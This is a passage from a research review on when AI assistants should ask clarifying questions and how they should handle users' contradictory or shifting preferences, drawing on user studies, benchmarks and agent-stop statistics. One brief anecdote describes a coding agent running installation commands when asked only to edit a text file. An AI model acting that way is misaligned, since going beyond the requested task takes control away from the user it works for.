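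Questions raised acceptance of good responses by 15 percentage points and of bad ones by 13. People became more willing to accept a response, but not clearly worse at telling good from bad. Two-thirds of the responses in the experiment contained an error. If only one in ten did, and the acceptance rates for good and bad responses stayed the same, questions would lead people to accept about 13 more good responses and one more bad one out of every 100 responses. That could be worthwhile when someone is choosing earbuds, but not when they are choosing a lease.

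Participants had nothing personal at stake and might check a real lease more carefully. Even so, after asking about part of a decision, an assistant can recheck that part of its answer against the user's firm requirements. Zheng and colleagues recommend this precaution, which requires nothing from the user.

### Questions in deployed products

Some products already ask before they start. Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for deep research, a mode for longer research tasks, and Anthropic's guide for developers who build agents. Coding agents can also pause mid-task. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, includes an example in which the agent stops to ask which workflow the user prefers and offers options. In another, a user asks for a change to a text file, but the agent starts running installation commands, so the user interrupts it and repeats the request.

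Anthropic has published figures on how often each kind of stop occurs in Claude Code, its coding agent. They cover 500,000 interactive sessions, according to the captions reproduced by MarketNews. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to Anthropic's findings as reproduced by CFA UK. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* summarises the most common reasons:

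| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | It seemed slow or stuck | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Vague requests, the main subject of the benchmarks above, caused only a small share of these stops. More often, Claude Code stopped to let the user choose among several ways to proceed. In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied missing context, and a well-timed question might have prevented some of these. But the figures do not show which of the agent's stops were necessary, so they do not establish whether it asks too much or too little.

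Experience also changes how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% as they gain experience. They also interrupt more often. Experienced users seem to prefer watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which means fewer routine requests.

### People differ in how they want to be asked

In a small study of health conversations, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), six people preferred an assistant that asked about their situation, three preferred one that did not, and one had no preference. Those who preferred the version without questions generally found its answers comprehensive and had less need to narrow them down.

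The position of the questions mattered too. Only one of ten participants directly answered questions placed in the middle or at the end of long replies, whereas nearly everyone had answered in an earlier study with shorter replies. Some people did not notice the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". So an assistant can't assume that a user who doesn't answer has no preference.

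*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a program that generates small applications, such as a trip planner, and marks the parts a user might want to change. Twelve people each used it for three tasks. Differences between people accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome the marks were, and the type of task accounted for 4%.

These percentages exaggerate the difference, because with twelve people and only three types of task, chance alone would produce about 31% and 6%. The result was also not statistically significant. There is better evidence in how people responded over time. Those who welcomed being asked in the first two sessions tended to welcome it in the third, and the correlation of 0.69 was significant, though still based on very few people.

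Participants acted on 42% of the marks. They rated the marks they ignored about as welcome as those they used, because an unused mark could still confirm a choice or suggest an idea. An assistant that judged its questions only by how many were answered would miss this benefit. People acted on 24% of marks the first time they saw them, but on only 13–15% of those shown again after being ignored.

The relevance of the marks seemed to matter more than their number. One participant wanted "better questions, not more questions". In a follow-up lasting three to four days, the program learned how each of three people liked to be asked. All three wanted one profile for all tasks, with sliders to adjust it when necessary. An assistant could similarly let the student choose how much it asks, instead of inferring this from her silence.

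### Interruption, delay and unattended work

People set time aside to fill in a questionnaire, so researchers can measure the burden by counting the questions and timing the answers. An assistant's question may arrive while the user is doing something else, and the work may stop until they reply. If the student leaves an assistant to search for flats overnight and it pauses after five minutes to ask about furniture, she may lose a night of searching, even though the question takes only three seconds to answer.

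Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, include these costs in a mathematical model of several agents that share one person's attention. The aim is to minimise the expected value of

Σ wᵢCᵢ + Σ cᵢSᵢ + Σ κᵢQᵢ + ηH

For task i, Cᵢ is the completion time, Sᵢ is the number of times the agent searches for the missing information, and Qᵢ is the number of questions it submits. H is the total number of answers the person gives. The penalties are wᵢ for each period of delay, cᵢ for each search, κᵢ for each interruption and η for each answer. Counting only questions and answers would leave out the delay and the searches.

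In this model, an agent can look for the answer itself before asking or while it waits. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Here p is the probability that the information is in the records, and α is the probability that one search finds it if it is there. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the student's emails mention whether she owns furniture, and each search would find such a message half the time. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. After enough failed searches, it is better to ask her than to search again.

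An agent with other work may do better to ask earlier. Suppose the student checks her messages every three hours on average, and the assistant has three hours of work that doesn't depend on her answer about furniture, such as looking up rents and travel times. If it asks at the start, her answer will probably arrive before that work is done, whereas asking at the end would leave it idle for about three hours. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. That saves her from replying, but if she has already seen the notification, it has still interrupted her.

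Asking early works only if the agent can see what is missing. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients added during the conversation came up in its first quarter. The gaps in HiL-Bench are not visible at the start. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore sometimes need to interrupt again, or make a provisional choice that the user can easily reverse.

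Several agents can also compete for the same person's attention. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The best order depends on all the waiting questions, so each agent cannot calculate its priority on its own. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In simulations, it reduced costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

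Many people do not face this problem yet. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of individual and organisational users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never had two agents working at once. In another group of accounts, 29% of users had five or more running at some point. For them, a question that seems reasonable on its own may be the fifth in a queue. Wang and colleagues assume in their model that every answer is correct, but a person working through such a queue may answer carelessly.

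## Contradictory and changing answers in conversations with AI assistants

In March the student tells her assistant that she can pay 600 francs a month. In September she asks it to book a viewing of a flat that rents for 750. A decision analyst would have asked her about the mismatch, and a questionnaire program that allows for noise in answers would have treated at least one answer as partly wrong. An assistant that talks with her for months will often encounter such conflicts, and not all of them are errors.

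### Four reasons for a conflict

Leaving aside deliberate misreporting, a later statement can conflict with an earlier one for four reasons.

| Reason | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | She gave both figures in a hurry, without working out her budget | Combine them with her other answers, or ask again |
| A changed mind | She has started a job | Use the new figure and retire the old one |
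| A different context | The flat at 750 francs is for a three-week internship in another city | Keep both figures, each with its condition |
| A preference formed by the conversation | After seeing several flats, she decides that a short journey is worth paying for | Use the new figure, but treat it as provisional |

Averaging makes sense for slips because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose the student's rent weight is 0.4 all along, and two careless answers imply 0.2 and 0.6. The average is right, and so is the flat it points to, o4. (An obvious typing error is different, and the assistant should simply discard it.)

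If her weight really was 0.2 in March and is 0.6 in September, averaging still selects o4, but o6 was best for her in March and o1 is best now. Her utility is 0.14 lower with o4 than with o1. Averaging fails in the same way if 0.2 applies to term time and 0.6 to the summer. If she formed her preference during the conversation, averaging includes an answer she gave before she had thought about the matter.

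Her words alone seldom show which reason applies, so the assistant has to consider what it had just shown her, how much time has passed, whether the task is the same, and whether she has mentioned a change in her life.

### How much people's answers shift

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered each time. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. They almost always gave the same answers on three easy pairs, but departed from their own usual answer 12–14% of the time on three pairs that divided opinion.

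The inconsistency does not seem to come from haste, because people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice (for one pair of patients, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). People were least consistent when their other answers implied the two patients had nearly equal claims.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. People therefore seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others, though fitting a model to 60 answers introduces errors of its own. When the researchers simulated people who always followed one fixed rule, the models from different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time.

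*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers to the repeated pairs changed 6–20% of the time on average. Some people took fewer of the patients' features into account as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear direction. The first group may have settled on a principle or grown tired of the task, and their choices alone cannot show which. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, which requires information about why an answer changed.

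Everyday preferences may behave differently from judgments about transplants. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those ratings might have moved anyway, but large shifts seem fairly common after an experience, though far from certain.

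### Updating over several turns

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models learn from a user's choices. A simulated traveller has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then finds out which one the traveller chose. The study compares language models and people with a program that applies Bayes' rule to all 624 possible sets of preferences.

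| Correct recommendations | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma, trained on the correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

A random guess would be right a third of the time. Most of the untrained models, which date from 2024 and 2025, hardly improved after the first round.

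Qiu and colleagues call the training in the fifth row Bayesian teaching. The model learns to imitate the program's recommendations, including its many early mistakes. Training on these recommendations worked better than training on the correct answers, probably because a reasonable guess shows the model how much it can conclude from the evidence so far. The correct answer in an early round depends on preferences nobody could have worked out yet. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and products they had not seen in training.

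Every method did worse with 500 real people, whose choices did not always match the preferences they had stated. The untrained models started well with these users but did not improve. Many people want cheap flights, so a model can do well by treating a user as typical, without learning anything about her.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the trained Gemma models more closely. The model trained with Bayesian teaching matched the Bayesian program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Replacing three of the user's choices with random ones made a significant difference, but replacing one did not, so the model can tolerate an occasional slip by the user.

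Shuffling the order of the user's earlier choices made no significant difference either. Order should not matter in this task, because the traveller's preferences never change, but an assistant should take it into account when its user can change her mind. Suppose the student cares mostly about either distance or rent, and each choice has a 90% chance of matching her preference at the time. She chooses the closer flat twice, then the cheaper flat twice. If her preference is fixed, the choices balance out, and the probability that she cares mostly about rent is 50%. If her preference has a 10% chance of changing between one choice and the next, the probability that she cares mostly about rent after the fourth choice is 91%.

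### Preferences in long conversations

An assistant with a long history of conversations has to find the relevant preference, notice if it is out of date, and decide whether it applies. Tests from 2026 show that models have trouble with all three.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the preferences of 100 invented users. Performance fell significantly as conversations got longer and as users expressed their preferences less directly, for example through complaints about past experiences. Models did well on multiple-choice questions, possibly because they could spot the option that differed from the rest, but they scored closer to chance when they had to judge one option at a time.

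HorizonBench tests models on preferences that change. Each simulated user has a six-month history, during which a life event changes some of her preferences. She mentions the event but doesn't say what she now prefers. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then she wants direct advice. The model has to choose among five replies, one of which fits her old preference.

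The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they all picked the outdated reply more often than an even spread of errors would produce. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history, so the test is harder than ordinary use.

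Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so finding those conversations was not the main problem. Adding a single sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. In some cases, a careful person might not have been able to infer the new preference either. For example, not everyone who gets promoted starts wanting direct advice, so the assistant may do better to ask.

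*PairPref* (2026) tests whether models recognize that a preference can matter in one context but not another, using 1,227 pairs of situations in which the same preference should affect only one of the two replies. For example, a user's love of spicy food matters when she asks for dinner ideas, but not when she is choosing a gift for her uncle. The eight models tested applied the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs, and gave suitable replies to both in only 4–18%.

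### DiscoverLLM

These tests assume that the user has a preference at every moment, even if it later changes. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead models a user who finds out what she wants during the conversation. It represents her intentions as a tree that runs from general to specific. Someone who asks for a poem about an animal may discover that she wants it to be about a pet, and then that the pet should be a cat.

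At the start, the simulated user knows only a few general intentions and can mention only those. She discovers a more specific one when the assistant asks about it directly or shows her a draft that satisfies it. Enough near misses also bring her closer to discovering it. A draft about a cat helps, but the question "What type of pet?" does not, because she has no answer yet.

The researchers built the trees from existing stories, articles and drawings. A language model listed the requirements that each work met, then made them gradually more general. For each reply, the assistant earned the reward

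newly discovered intentions − min(λ · max(0, length − τ), 1)

Here τ is the length at which the penalty begins, and λ sets how fast it grows. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a reply that uncovers an intention never scores below zero. The researchers sampled several replies at each turn and trained two small models on the highest-scoring ones. They also trained some versions on comparisons between better and worse replies.

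On creative writing, the best version of Qwen3-8B uncovered 45.2% of the intentions that distinguished the models, compared with 39.0% for the same model with only a prompt to help users explore. On technical writing, the other model, Llama 3.1, did not improve. Prompting Llama to help users explore made it worse, mainly because it asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer. That result is partly due to how Kim and colleagues designed those users.

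They then had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the DiscoverLLM version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted version. If each group had 25 people, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. People who used DiscoverLLM were also satisfied earlier in the conversation and tended to finish sooner. Some found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it had removed an idea they only wanted to adjust.

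The simulated users never give up an intention once they have discovered it. To check whether this was realistic, the researchers read all 75 conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four, or 5.3%. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 13%. Each conversation also covered only one writing session, about 15 minutes on average, and reversals may be more common over months or when something is at stake.

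The simulation also assumes that the assistant can bring out only intentions that are already in the tree, which is harder to check. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a real person may adopt an idea because the assistant suggested it. In the conversation, this would look the same as the person discovering an intention they already had.

### What a stored profile should contain

A profile that stores only "rent limit: 600 francs" leaves out most of what the assistant needs to interpret a later, conflicting answer. A better entry would be "600 francs, for her own flat in term time, stated in March, before she had a job". It should also record whether the user gave the limit unprompted, agreed to a suggestion, or left the assistant to infer it.

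*Promptile* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and found similar needs. Many preferences made sense only in context. For example, "make this simple enough for a primary school student" referred to the answer just before it. People also refined their wording during a session, and one participant kept using the refined version afterwards. Another did not think a prompt that had worked badly was worth saving, even if it expressed what they wanted.

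*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each preference with a condition, such as "show each step" when "solving algebra". It also keeps one summary of the user that lasts across sessions and another that resets each session. In tests with simulated users, it reduced the user's effort but completed about as many tasks as a strong rival method. The part that extracts preferences from conversations found 97.5% of them, but only 38% of what it extracted was correct. Later steps filter the results, but a system without a filter would save many preferences the user doesn't have.

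The kidney studies suggest storing a range of weights when the choice is close. If the student goes back and forth between flats o4 and o6, her rent weight is probably near 0.29, where the two tie. Replacing the stored weight after each answer would make the profile swing back and forth too.

After a life event, the assistant should mark the related preferences as uncertain. It can then ask, "Now that you have a job, is 600 francs still your limit?" Deleting the preferences would usually be a mistake, since most events in Li and colleagues' study did not produce a large shift.

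### Letting the model answer for the user

A program can give a language model a description of the student's preferences and have it estimate how much she would pay for each flat, instead of asking her. This saves her time, but the estimates may depend on how the program words the request.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models two kinds of question about an imaginary user's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels. For the first kind, the models estimated the most she would pay for an item. For the second, they compared two items at their listed prices and estimated how much the second item's price would have to change to make her indifferent between them.

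Suppose a model choosing between two rentals, o1 and o4, says she would pay up to 620 francs for o1 and 790 for o4. Their actual rents are 400 and 600 francs, so o1 would leave her 220 francs better off and o4 only 190, which implies that she prefers o1 by 30 francs. If she also says that o4 could cost 40 francs more before she became indifferent between the two, that implies she prefers o4 by 40 francs, which contradicts her first answer.

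The researchers wrote nine descriptions of preferences, three for each type of product, and asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. For five of the six models, no single set of values could explain the average answers for any of the nine descriptions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four descriptions. The table covers 48 comparisons between the two kinds of question for each model.

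| Model | Answers differed by more than chance | Answers favoured opposite options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen's figures may be low because its answers varied more from one call to the next, which makes a real difference harder to detect, rather than because it was more consistent. For hotels, its answers were the furthest of all from any single set of values, with a typical error of 45% of the price. For apartments, the typical error was 2–6% of the rent across the six models. These conflicts remain after averaging, so asking the same question more often would not remove them.

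Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions. People contradict themselves too, as the preference reversals showed, so we can't tell from the study whether models are less consistent than the users they stand in for. The study also did not test accuracy, and a model's answers about a person could be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

Even if models were no worse than people, their contradictions would be harder to notice. The student can explain why she gave two different answers, but when a program asks a model only one kind of question, nobody sees the conflict, and the developer's choice of question can decide which flat she gets. The model may also describe a typical student's preferences instead of hers, as the untrained models in the flight test seem to have done with real travellers. Ford and colleagues advise developers to check a model's judgments against real people's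 where possible.

### Pointing out contradictions or resolving them silently

Decision analysts pointed out contradictions because they wanted clients to think again. An assistant also has reason to point them out because the user usually knows why her answers differ and the assistant does not. HorizonBench shows how much one added sentence of explanation can help a model. If the assistant doesn't ask, it may guess wrongly why she changed her answer, and that guess can stay in her profile for months.

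On the other hand, every question takes time, and many contradictions involve options so close in value that the user would lose little by choosing either. Pointing out a contradiction can also push people towards an answer that merely agrees with their last one. Most of the people Tversky questioned about their inconsistent choices between gambles did not want to change them.

There is little direct evidence on how users react when an assistant points out a contradiction. The closest comes from the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which a window appeared after each choice, named the patient who was about to get the kidney and let people go back. They did so in under 2% of trials, even for pairs of patients on which they often gave a different answer in another session. Simply asking "Are you sure?" therefore seems to have very little effect. But the window did not mention any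 earlier answer, so the study does not show how people would have reacted to seeing the conflict.

As with other questions, the assistant should ask about a contradiction only if the answer could change its recommendation. If the student's answers imply rent weights of 0.3 and 0.4, o4 is best either way, but if they imply 0.2 and 0.6, the best option could be o6 or o1, and the assistant should ask. When the stakes are low, the assistant can also choose one interpretation and tell her: "I've searched up to 750 francs because you mentioned your new job." She can then correct it without answering a question first.

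If the assistant asks about a contradiction, it should quote both statements and allow for both to be true: "In March you said 600 francs, and this flat costs 750. Has your limit changed, or is this one an exception?" The user can then explain the difference without withdrawing either answer.
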